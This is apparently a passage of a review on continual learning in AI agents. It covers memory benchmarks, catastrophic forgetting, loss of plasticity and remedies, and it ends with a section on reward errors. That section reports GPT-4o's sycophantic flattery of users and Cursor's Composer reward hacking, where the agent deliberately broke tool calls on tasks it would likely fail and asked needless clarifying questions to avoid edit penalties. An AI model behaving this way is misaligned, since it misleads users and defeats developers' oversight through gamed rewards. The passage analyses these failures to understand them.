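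Li and colleagues also compare JitRL with WebRL, which uses reinforcement learning to train the weights. On a smaller set of web tasks, JitRL succeeded on 60.0 per cent and WebRL on 46.1 per cent. JitRL also cost much less, about $290 compared with about $9,900. The scores are weak evidence of which way of learning is better, because the two systems used different base models and JitRL's figure is for its final attempt at each task.

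JitRL can choose only among actions that the model proposes or has tried before, so it cannot teach the model an action it would never propose. It also inherits the mistakes of the model that scores the actions. If that model gives a harmful click a score of +3, the click becomes more likely every time the agent returns to that page.

### Measuring gain

An agent that performs well after a month of work may have learned a great deal, or it may have been good from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running every system twice. In the *stateful* run, the system works through a sequence of related problems and keeps what it has learned. In the *stateless* run, it meets each of the same problems with no memory of the others. The gain is the difference between the average rewards:

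g = r(stateful) − r(stateless)

A system that starts near the maximum has little room to improve, so they also divide by the room it had:

normalised gain = (r(stateful) − r(stateless)) / (r(max) − r(stateless))

If a system averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15. Its normalised gain is that gain as a share of the possible improvement, which is 0.15 / 0.60, or 0.25. A stronger system that went from 0.80 to 0.85 would also have a normalised gain of 0.25, although memory added only a third as much to its score.

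The problems must contain something to learn that the model could not already know. In the database task, for example, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews in a database with obscure column names. Prices are in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 queries per question, and a correct answer earns more reward if it took fewer queries. An agent that remembers the layout therefore scores higher. After question 20 the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

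The benchmark has six such domains, and two or three experts reviewed each one. The last column gives the normalised gain of the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, calculated from the totals for each domain.

| Domain | Problems | What the system can learn | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 12 | Growth rates and price effects across three furniture stores | 71 |
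| Database queries | 40 | Table layout and units | 25 |
| Radio spectrum monitoring | 90 | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | 24 |
| Software repair | 19 | Where the important code and tests are in two projects | 23 |
| Disease studies | 20 | Factors that affect survival across five differently designed studies | 7 |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three kinds of opponent | 3 |

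The average is 25.4 per cent, but nearly half of it comes from sales forecasting. The same model learned almost nothing about its poker opponents in 120 hands, even though one of them called every bet.

### Full context against dedicated memory

The main finding of Asawa and colleagues is that keeping the whole history in context worked better than using systems built to manage memory. Their June 2026 results include three such systems: *Notepad*, which has the model keep structured notes; *Mem0*, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant; and *ACE*, which maintains a playbook and updates it after each problem. They also tested Claude Code, a coding agent that summarises its conversation when the conversation gets long. In the table, a reward of 0 means performance equal to GPT-5.4 without memory, 100 is the maximum, and the cost covers all six domains.

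| Model | Method | Reward (%) | Normalised gain (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full context | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30 |
| | Claude Code | 19.0 | 23.9 | $39 |
| | Notepad | 3.5 | 18.2 | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full context | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18 |
| | Mem0 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18 |
| | Notepad | 8.0 | 7.8 | $14 |
| | ACE | 4.6 | 8.6 | $63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full context | −5.6 | 6.2 | $15 |
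| | Notepad | −0.2 | 9.4 | $13 |

The finding is well supported for ACE, which cost the most and learned little, and for notes with Sonnet and GPT-5.4. It is less certain as a general rule, because Mem0 gained as much as full context with the same model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with notes than without them. The figures are also noisy, with an uncertainty of ±9.1 points for GPT-5.4 with full context.

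On 25 November 2026, Sonnet with full context still had the highest reward on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, at 19.6 per cent, but Claude Code now matched its gain of 24.1 per cent. Mem0's gain was 22.4 per cent, compared with 18.9 per cent for full context with the same model. The leaderboard still had only 12 systems, none using a model released after April 2026.

Memory can do harm when the agent records the wrong lesson. Sonnet with a notepad won about 202 fewer big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 poker hands than it did with no memory. Asawa and colleagues also describe an agent that overreacted to its latest result. After forecasting sales for 2034, it decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year until 2039. Its score dipped slightly, so a year later it decided it had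 underestimated demand and forecast growth of 16 per cent a year, reaching 580 in 2040. Long-run demand had changed little between the two forecasts.

Other agents had the right information but did not use it. In the fifteenth disease study, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, but the study lacked the variables that defined 28 of them. Earlier studies had included some of those variables, but the agent decided the 28 groups did not apply and gave them all the same figures. In the database task, agents often stuck to early mistakes about the layout even when feedback showed their answers were wrong.

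Asawa and colleagues also looked separately at the first problem after each change in a task, when an agent can rely only on its earlier experience. GPT-5.4 with full context gained almost nothing on these problems, so its improvement came mostly from adapting again within each phase. Sonnet with a notepad carried over the most knowledge but was slower to adapt to new information.

The gain has weaknesses as a measure. A system can gain a lot simply because it performed very poorly without memory. In the disease studies, Sonnet with a notepad had both the largest gain and the lowest reward of all 12 systems. The researchers also ran each stateless baseline only once per domain. In software repair, the baselines of the five systems that used GPT-5.4 ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 out of 19, a spread larger than all but one of the gains measured against them.

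The sequences are also short. Twelve sales forecasts or 40 database questions produce far less history than months of work, which favours keeping the full history in context. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether a long context can replace other forms of learning in a real job, and the benchmark does not yet include a comparison with updating the weights.

The order and similarity of the tasks matter too. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 linked tasks in each of five domains, found that working through tasks in sequence generally helped, but the gains varied widely across models and domains. If a benchmark puts tasks in sequence without examining how they relate, a small gain could mean that the agent failed to learn or that nothing from the earlier tasks applied to the later ones. *AgentCL* addresses this problem with controlled sequences. According to *From AutoResearch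 to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), these sequences cover coding, research and language reasoning, and test whether an agent can combine what it learned in separate tasks.

### Practice at an unfamiliar board game

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tests learning over much longer tasks. Its benchmark, EBR-bench, uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure board game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The game is mostly text on cards, so poor vision is not a serious obstacle. Agents play the first five days of the story, which take an experienced person two to four hours, and can achieve up to 21 objectives. They can use the rules, a card database and a folder for notes.

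In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026), agents played the game 10 or 30 times. Their scores stayed roughly flat and far below an experienced human player's score of 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier, but only because their scores were higher from the start.

The agents' play helps explain why. Damage in this game, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue a round and so gets 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and got about 7.7 rounds, not much better than the 5.3 of random play. The agents also rarely tried different decks, although the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest and most of their games were free practice. Reading an expert's advice helped them achieve only 2 to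 3.5 more objectives. The agents therefore made limited use of even good notes, so poor notes were only part of the problem. A more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions later helped more.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes several later changes to the test. An agent now plays ten times, and its score is the better of the last two games. Since late July, there has also been a separate *learning score*, which is this score minus the score from a run of only two games, where the agent has to do its best immediately. If a model achieves 12 objectives after practice and 9 without it, its learning score is 3. A model that achieves 16 either way has a higher main score, but its learning score is 0 because it learned nothing measurable from the extra games.

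For a human baseline, Epoch AI recruited 15 people with varied experience of the game, of whom 13 stayed in the study. They used nearly the same information and could play up to ten games each, with a bonus for high scores. The best human player so far has completed all 21 objectives.

Generality Labs, an auditing organisation hired by Epoch AI, reviewed the original version in July 2026. It praised the game as a test but found that the set-up for notes and memory probably held the agents back. Agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before the software summarises their history, and letting them play many more games. They also wanted runs without notes or summaries, to show what these contribute.

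Epoch AI answered the last suggestion with the learning score, which is only a partial substitute because agents still take notes in the two-game run. It tried 18 games and found little benefit for the extra cost. It declined to help agents with their notes or warn them about summaries because managing these is part of the ability it wants to measure. That is reasonable for predicting how a model will perform in an ordinary product, but Epoch AI accepts that the benchmark probably does not show the most that models can learn.

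Keeping more of the history during a long task helps some models and hurts others. The software normally summarises older text when a session reaches 250,000 tokens. In August, Epoch AI compared this limit with one close to each model's full context. With the smaller limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower, and three other models' scores differed by less than 5 points.

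At the time of the audit, learning scores were close to zero or negative. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained two to three.

High scores also rose because of one overpowered card. In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had exploited it to achieve a perfect score in more than half its attempts. The best human player had used the same card, so this was legitimate play, but it let a player avoid much of what the benchmark was meant to test. Epoch AI banned the card and replaced the scores of three other recent models with results under the new rule. It left older scores unchanged after checking that the ban made little difference to several other strong models.

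Astra has also done well on a test of how quickly a system learns a new environment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline in interactive puzzles. This is evidence of fast learning within a puzzle, which is a different ability from keeping useful lessons over ten long games.

By early December 2026, newer models had made clear progress on that too. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games. The claim that they were first is hard to reconcile with the five objectives that Opus 5.5 had already gained, unless that result depended on its particular setting.

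The comparison with people is approximate. Epoch AI cannot erase a person's experience between games, so it measures human learning as the difference in score between the first two games and the last two. People knew that their early games would not count, which may have lowered their starting scores and exaggerated how much they learned. If so, the remaining gap between people and the newest models on this game is smaller than it appears.

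## Forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn

An agent that learns only by keeping notes doesn't change its model's weights, so the model keeps its earlier abilities. Training that changes the weights can cause two problems, both of which a system that updates itself for years has to avoid. The network can lose old abilities while it learns something new, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*, and it can gradually become worse at learning anything new, which is called *loss of plasticity*.

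### Why new learning erases old

A program with two weights is enough to show forgetting. Suppose it predicts how many degrees a living room will warm up in an afternoon:

rise = w₁ × sun + w₂ × stove

One input is 1 if the sky is clear and 0 if it is cloudy, and the other is 1 if the stove is lit and 0 if it is cold. In reality, sunshine adds 1 degree and the stove adds 3. The program first trains on clear weekends with the stove lit, when the room warms by 4 degrees. Both weights start at zero and receive identical updates, so they end at 2 each, which correctly predicts the 4 degrees of warming.

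The program then trains on clear weekdays with a cold stove, when the room warms by 1 degree. The program predicts 2, so training lowers w₁. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to its input, and the stove's input is 0, so w₂ stays at 2. Once w₁ reaches 1, the weekday prediction is right, but the weekend prediction has dropped from 4 to 3.

The program had enough capacity for both tasks, since weights of 1 and 3 fit them perfectly. But the training objective did not include the weekend error. If the program had alternated between weekday and weekend examples, with a step size of 0.5, each round would have moved the weights a quarter of the remaining distance to their correct values. After ten rounds, the weights would have been about 1.06 and 2.94.

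The same thing happens in language models, where billions of weights serve many tasks at once. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned a chat model with 7 billion weights on new documents. Its score for following instructions fell by nearly 15 points and its math score by more than 25. The tested abilities that post-training had improved most also tended to fall most, with a correlation of about 0.9. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to push a model partway back towards its pretrained state.

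### Networks that stop learning

A network can lose plasticity even when forgetting doesn't matter. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave the main demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature*. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two of 1,000 kinds of picture from the ImageNet collection, such as cats and houses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images and was tested on 200 others. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant that the network was learning less well.

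The network reached 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th, it did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Changing the step size altered when the decline began but did not prevent it.

In another test, the team trained a network on five kinds of image and added five more at a time, up to 100. At first, its earlier training helped. After 40 kinds, it began to do worse than a new network trained from scratch on the same images, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. Forgetting cannot explain the decline, because the network kept training on the old kinds too.

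The most dramatic failure was in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk using PPO, a policy gradient method that developers also use on language models. The friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, and the robot coped less well with each change. Even with constant friction, it improved for only about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and by 20 million steps it was failing every episode. This happened because the robot's changing behaviour still altered its training data.

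Inside the failing networks, many units had become almost inactive, the remaining ones had become more alike, and the weights had often grown large. A unit that outputs zero for every input receives no gradient, so ordinary training cannot revive it. The proposed remedy, *continual backpropagation*, replaces such units. It keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

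u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and the w's are its outgoing weights. Every so often, the algorithm replaces the unit with the lowest score by giving it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit does not disturb what the network already does. Because the new unit's score therefore starts at zero, the algorithm protects it from replacement for a while. In one 512-unit layer, this replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

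Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of learning ability in the 100-class test. It also kept the robot improving, but only when combined with a slight penalty on large weights. The method adds little overhead because it stores only a score and an age for each unit. But the score mostly reflects the last few hundred updates, so a unit needed for a task that has not come up recently could score low and be replaced. The experiments did not test whether replacing such units makes forgetting worse. Sutton, one of the researchers, has included the idea in his plans for Oak Lab.

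### Plasticity in language models

These were small networks by current standards. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for the same problem in text models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that encodes words. The team trained each model on 5 billion tokens in each of eight languages in turn, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy.

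The two smallest models became slower to learn Vietnamese straight after the first cycle. One with 83 million weights got worse only after the seventh. Larger models first became better at it, because the other languages helped, and declined later. The decline began after about T blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of weights:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

A model ten times larger can therefore train on only about 6.7 times as many tokens before it declines. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and after 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The first prediction fits earlier evidence that models of that size become harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens.

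Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale delays the problem but doesn't solve it. The delay could be very long. For a model with 671 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the formula puts it at about 390 trillion tokens, or 26 times as many as that model was pretrained on. This is only a rough guess, because the largest model tested was about 2,000 times smaller. The effects were also small, and the experiment did not include reinforcement learning, which did the most damage in the robot.

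Models can lose plasticity even without sudden changes of task. Three of the smaller models did so when all eight languages were mixed together, although the largest of the three kept its plasticity longer than when the languages came one at a time. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) likewise found the loss less serious when tasks changed gradually. This is encouraging for deployed systems whose users' habits shift slowly.

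Researchers still disagree about why networks lose the ability to learn. One possible explanation is that units become inactive. In one of the language models, more than 95 per cent of the units in a single layer were nearly inactive, but the model with the worst decline showed no steady increase in such units. Another explanation is that as weights grow, each update becomes smaller relative to them. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) supports this view and reports that raising the learning rate again can restore much of the network's ability to learn new features.

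### RL's Razor

Forgetting depends heavily on where the training data come from. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. It trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used GRPO without its usual penalty for moving away from a reference model.

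With either method, a model can learn more of a new task if it is allowed to forget more of the old ones, so the team trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared them at equal performance on the new task. As the new skill improved, scores on older tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on older tasks.

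The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's. The measure is the *KL divergence*, averaged over the new task's prompts:

D = Σ p₀ log(p₀ / p)

The sum is over possible answers, p₀ is the original model's probability for an answer, and p is the tuned model's. D is large when tuning has nearly eliminated answers that the original model often gave.

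For example, suppose a model can solve a problem correctly by algebra or with a diagram. Reinforcement learning rewards both methods, but the supervised examples all use diagrams.

| Answer | Original model (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, by algebra | 60 | 84.9 | 1 |
| Right, with a diagram | 10 | 14.1 | 98 |
| Wrong | 30 | 1 | 1 |
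| D | 0 | 0.78 | 3.25 |

Both tuned models are right 99 per cent of the time, but supervised fine-tuning has moved the model about four times as far as reinforcement learning has. Reinforcement learning strengthens right answers the model already gives and can leave their proportions unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a policy gradient ends at the fully successful policy closest to where it started. They call this tendency RL's Razor.

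They tested the prediction most thoroughly on a small image network that had learned to recognise clothing and was then tuned to tell even digits from odd ones. D accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the total change in its weights accounted for 34 per cent. In the language models, D accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

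Two more experiments suggest that the data matter more than the algorithm. In the first, the team calculated the set of correct digit labels closest to the original network's own answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second, a language model trained only on its own correct answers forgot about as little as one trained with GRPO, so GRPO's use of wrong answers does not explain its advantage.

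### Replications and exceptions

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached the same conclusion across several tasks and model families, and also attributed the advantage to on-policy data. It suggests that collecting new answers from the model only at the start of each pass through the data would be more efficient. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a short run of reinforcement learning raised a score on grade-school mathematics from 44.8 to 47.2 per cent, with average forgetting of only 0.2 points. This result is weaker support because the gain was also small. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

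Supervised fine-tuning does not always do worse than reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used worked examples from a large Qwen model to train a smaller Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models. Gemma forgot across a much broader range of tasks than the smaller Qwen model, which beat the reinforcement learning models on one difficult science test. This fits RL's Razor, since the examples were probably closer to what the smaller Qwen model would have written than to what Gemma would have. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traced most forgetting to tokens where the model strongly predicted one continuation but the example contained another. Ignoring those tokens during training nearly eliminated forgetting on its benchmarks.

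How far a model drifts from its starting point does not fully explain how much it forgets. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* reports on two models that had drifted almost equally far, but one retained 95 per cent of its earlier performance and the other 83 per cent. The study measured distance differently from Shenfeld and colleagues, so it does not directly contradict their result.

The idea that reinforcement learning solves forgetting faces the strongest challenge. Much of the optimism came from a 2025 test by Lai and colleagues, described in Wolfe's *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, in which a vision-language model with 7 billion weights learned seven tasks in sequence. Its final average accuracy was 54 per cent with supervised fine-tuning, while reinforcement learning did about as well as training on all seven tasks together. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *RL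 Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that the datasets were two to seven years older than the model, so its pretraining data may have included similar material. They used five tasks released in 2025, including navigation and reading financial charts, and found that models trained with standard reinforcement learning did forget.

GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model didn't prevent this, and it made new tasks harder to learn. The penalty measures changes on the new task's prompts, but forgetting depends on changes in answers to the old prompts. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on the damage:

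loss on the old task ≤ B √(HD / 2)

B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is now the average divergence per token on the *old* task. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0002 per token limits the loss to 10 points. With 1,000 tokens, the limit rises to 32 points because small changes can accumulate over a long answer.

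The two results are compatible. Shenfeld and colleagues tuned a general model on one new task at a time, and how far the model moved from its starting point on that task was a good guide to the damage to its other abilities, though this may not hold after several unrelated tasks. There is good evidence that reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting, but it comes mostly from models with a few billion weights and from sequences of no more than seven tasks.

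### Forgetting within one training run

Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting even when the set of questions never changes. Questions that a model always gets right stop contributing to GRPO updates, while updates for other questions keep changing its weights. Shen, Milani and colleagues isolated this effect in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026). They saved the better-than-average answers from GRPO runs, then trained new copies of the starting model to imitate them, either in their original order or shuffled.

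They measured learning as the rise from each question's starting success rate to its highest rate during training, and forgetting as the fall from that peak by the end. The net gain is learning minus forgetting. A third version kept the original order but replayed stored answers from earlier in the run. Each cell below shows points gained, then points lost. The replay figures are calculated from the changes that the study reports.

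| Task and model | Original order | Original order with replay | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 54.0 / 9.5 | 50.6 / 8.7 | 48.6 / 7.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6 / 7.9 | 15.3 / 6.2 | 14.0 / 3.6 |
| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B | 16.5 / 7.3 | 15.3 / 4.9 | 14.3 / 4.4 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-3B | 28.4 / 4.7 | 26.5 / 3.6 | 25.4 / 2.9 |
| Programming, Llama3.2-3B | 41.8 / 12.4 | 38.7 / 10.4 | 37.5 / 4.3 |
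| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.8 / 7.3 | 31.5 / 0.4 | 33.4 / 2.8 |

The original order caused more forgetting every time, although the training material was identical. Qwen2.5-3B lost half of what it had gained in mathematics. Replay reduced forgetting in all six cases but also reduced the peak gains, and the net result improved in only three. Replay helped more consistently when models had 64 attempts at each question, raising the share they could solve by 0.7 to 7.2 percentage points.

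Shen and colleagues then added replay to actual reinforcement learning. The models forgot less, scored similarly or better on first attempts, and solved substantially more problems when given many attempts. This offers a partial remedy for the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found after tuning. All the models had 3 billion weights or fewer.

### What the remedies store, update and cost

Replay works because it brings the error on old data back into the calculation, as alternating between weekdays and weekends did in the living room example. The other remedies are meant to protect old abilities without keeping old data.

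| Remedy | What it stores | What it updates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old examples or successful answers | All the trainable weights | Storage, privacy and extra training on each update |
| Small added modules | The original model and a small set of extra weights | Only the extra weights | Often less learning, and a way to choose between modules |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | A large table of memory slots and a record of their normal use | A few slots for each new piece of material | A model with this kind of memory built in |
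| Nested Learning | Several blocks of weights | Fast blocks often, slow blocks rarely | A different model design, and capacity that can still fill up |
| The sleep framework | The same blocks, plus new modules | Mostly the new modules | Time offline and a growing number of active weights |

Replay is simple when a developer has the old data, but a language model's old data may include trillions of tokens that the person updating it has never had. Keeping user records from a deployed system also requires permission. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why supervised fine-tuning needs replay more than reinforcement learning does. If the fine-tuning examples contain only new behaviour, the best solution gives the old behaviour zero probability. Reinforcement learning with a target that includes the old behaviour can keep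 it, and replay then mainly compensates for batches too small to represent everything.

Small added modules, such as the adapters in CLaaS, leave the original weights untouched, so removing a module restores the original model. But while the module is active, it can change answers to old questions. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that adapters often reduced forgetting but also made the model learn less of the new material.

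Their own method, DiSC, did better on both. It splits each document and shows the beginning to a frozen copy of the model. The model is then trained to predict the next sentence as that copy does, but without seeing the beginning, so it has to learn what the beginning contained. Models trained this way learned more from the documents than with ordinary fine-tuning and lost fewer than 5 points in both instruction following and mathematics. DiSC is useful for news or company records, which provide no reward for reinforcement learning. But *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) argues that a teacher copy can also cause forgetting if its answers differ too much from those of the model being trained. This argument assumes that forgetting follows KL divergence.

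Sparse memory fine-tuning makes updates much more selective. The model contains a large table of memory slots and reads only a few of them for each token. Training on new material changes only the slots that this material uses much more than ordinary text does. A fact about a new product might change a few hundred slots and leave the slots used for grammar unchanged. This reduces overlap between tasks, although two facts that use the same slots can still interfere with each other.

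Luo and colleagues similarly protect ordinary weights. After each task, their method marks the weights that changed most, which they assume matter most to that task, and penalises later changes to them. The method stores no old data, and it reduced forgetting in their five-task tests. Over a longer sequence, this protection could hinder new learning. If each task marked a different 5 per cent of the weights, all of them would be protected after 20 tasks, and the penalty would apply to any further learning.

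### Nested Learning and the sleep framework

Nested Learning, a 2025 proposal from Google researchers, fills the gap between a model's short-lived context and its fixed weights with blocks of weights that update at different speeds. In its Hope design, one block might update every 1,000 steps and adapt to recent material, while the next updates every 10,000 and changes little. This design only postpones forgetting, because the network's capacity is fixed and each block eventually has to overwrite something.

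The *sleep framework* adds a phase in which the model stops taking in new material and moves recent learning into more stable weights. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented it in October 2026, and Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Language Models Need Sleep*. Before a fast block overwrites itself, the system:

- calculates the block's new weights without applying them yet;
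- adds a small new module to the next slower block;
- trains only that module, so that the model with the new fast weights still answers as the old model did;
- applies the new weights and clears temporary modules from the fast block.

A second stage, called *dreaming*, builds on SEAL's self-edits, mainly by having the model sometimes use an unrelated part of the network for variety when it writes its training material.

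Behrouz and colleagues repeated SEAL's test of answering questions about a passage without seeing it:

| Method | Correct after one passage (%) | Correct after 200 passages together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the passage | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep with four update speeds | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the improvement over fine-tuning depends on dreaming. The test also provides little evidence about forgetting, because it used all 200 passages in a single training run instead of introducing them one after another.

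In a more relevant test, models learned, one after the other, to translate from two languages missing from their pretraining, Kalamang and Manchu. A model that relied on its context lost most of its gains, while the version with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. A model trained with ordinary fine-tuning forgot at least one language so badly that it did worse than the context-only model.

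This is promising evidence that consolidation can protect recent learning, but a sequence of two languages is very short, and the base models named in the paper have only 1 to 8 billion weights. The image networks that Dohare and colleagues tested also did well on their first two tasks, and their failure became clear only over hundreds or thousands more.

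## Errors from user feedback, and how changing systems are checked

A system can keep all its old abilities and still get worse in use, because training strengthens whatever the reward favours. Suppose a chatbot gives flattering answers half the time and accurate ones otherwise. Users approve of 80 per cent of the flattering answers and 70 per cent of the accurate ones, and each approval earns a reward of 1. If one weight controls the probability p of flattery through the usual logistic curve, the average push on that weight is:

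0.8 p(1 − p) − 0.7 p(1 − p) = 0.1 p(1 − p)

This is positive for any p between 0 and 1, so the weight keeps rising. With a step size of 1, flattery grows from 50 to 90 per cent of answers in about 130 average updates. Approval rises from 75 to 79 per cent over the same period, so a developer who tracked only approval would see steady improvement while accurate answers fell from 50 to 10 per cent.

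A second reward signal can prevent this if it has enough weight. Suppose a quality check scores accurate answers 0.05 higher than flattering ones, while user approval scores flattering answers 0.10 higher. If approval makes up 20 per cent of the total reward, accurate answers score 0.02 higher overall, but at 40 per cent, flattering answers score 0.01 higher. The two score equally at one third, so a fairly small change in the mixture can reverse what the model learns.

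### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI believes that something like this happened to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 made the model *sycophantic*: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's account includes no test that removed the ratings alone, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

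OpenAI trained the update, reviewed it and released it as a fixed version, so the model was not learning in real time. In the review, the standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test's measures included thumbs ratings, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to get good ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions.

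OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

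Cursor's Composer learns from live use, with a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues describe two ways it learned to avoid penalties without doing better work.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so a failed attempt could receive a negative reward but a broken call received none. If success is worth 1, failure is worth −1 and the agent has a 20 per cent chance of success, a real attempt averages −0.6 and a broken call 0. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as failures.

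The second, subtler loophole was that part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, but Composer received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward made it better to stop asking and start editing. Cursor's staff noticed through monitoring that the rate of editing had begun to fall steeply, and they changed the reward.

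Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but argue that it is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will react badly. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. This is true by definition, but it is doubtful whether the reward does capture what users want.

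The evidence only partly supports their argument. Both loopholes developed while real people were using the systems, and staff caught the second by watching a statistic. Each question may have looked reasonable to the person who received it, since the pattern was visible only across many sessions. In the GPT-4o trial, users seemed to like the worse model. Real users probably make it harder for a model to keep using a hack that visibly breaks their code, but they offer much less protection against behaviour they enjoy or cannot see.

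### How a system changes its raters

So far, the users' preferences have stayed fixed. But a deployed system can affect who rates it and what those people want, which is one way an agent changes its own environment. Suppose the chatbot's users form two equal groups, and half of the group that prefers accuracy stops using the flattering chatbot.

| Users | Approval of flattering answers (%) | Approval of accurate answers (%) |
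|---|---|---|
| Those who enjoy flattery | 95 | 60 |
| Those who prefer accuracy | 65 | 80 |
| Everyone, at first | 80 | 70 |
| Everyone who remains | 85 | 67 |

Flattery's lead grows from 10 points to 18 even though nobody has changed their mind. The next round of training then pushes towards flattery almost twice as hard. The people who stay may change too. Someone praised for months might start to find an ordinary correction rude and give it a thumbs-down. A developer who surveyed only current users would miss the people who left and could mistake the new taste for the original one. Keeping some users on an older version would give the developer a better comparison.

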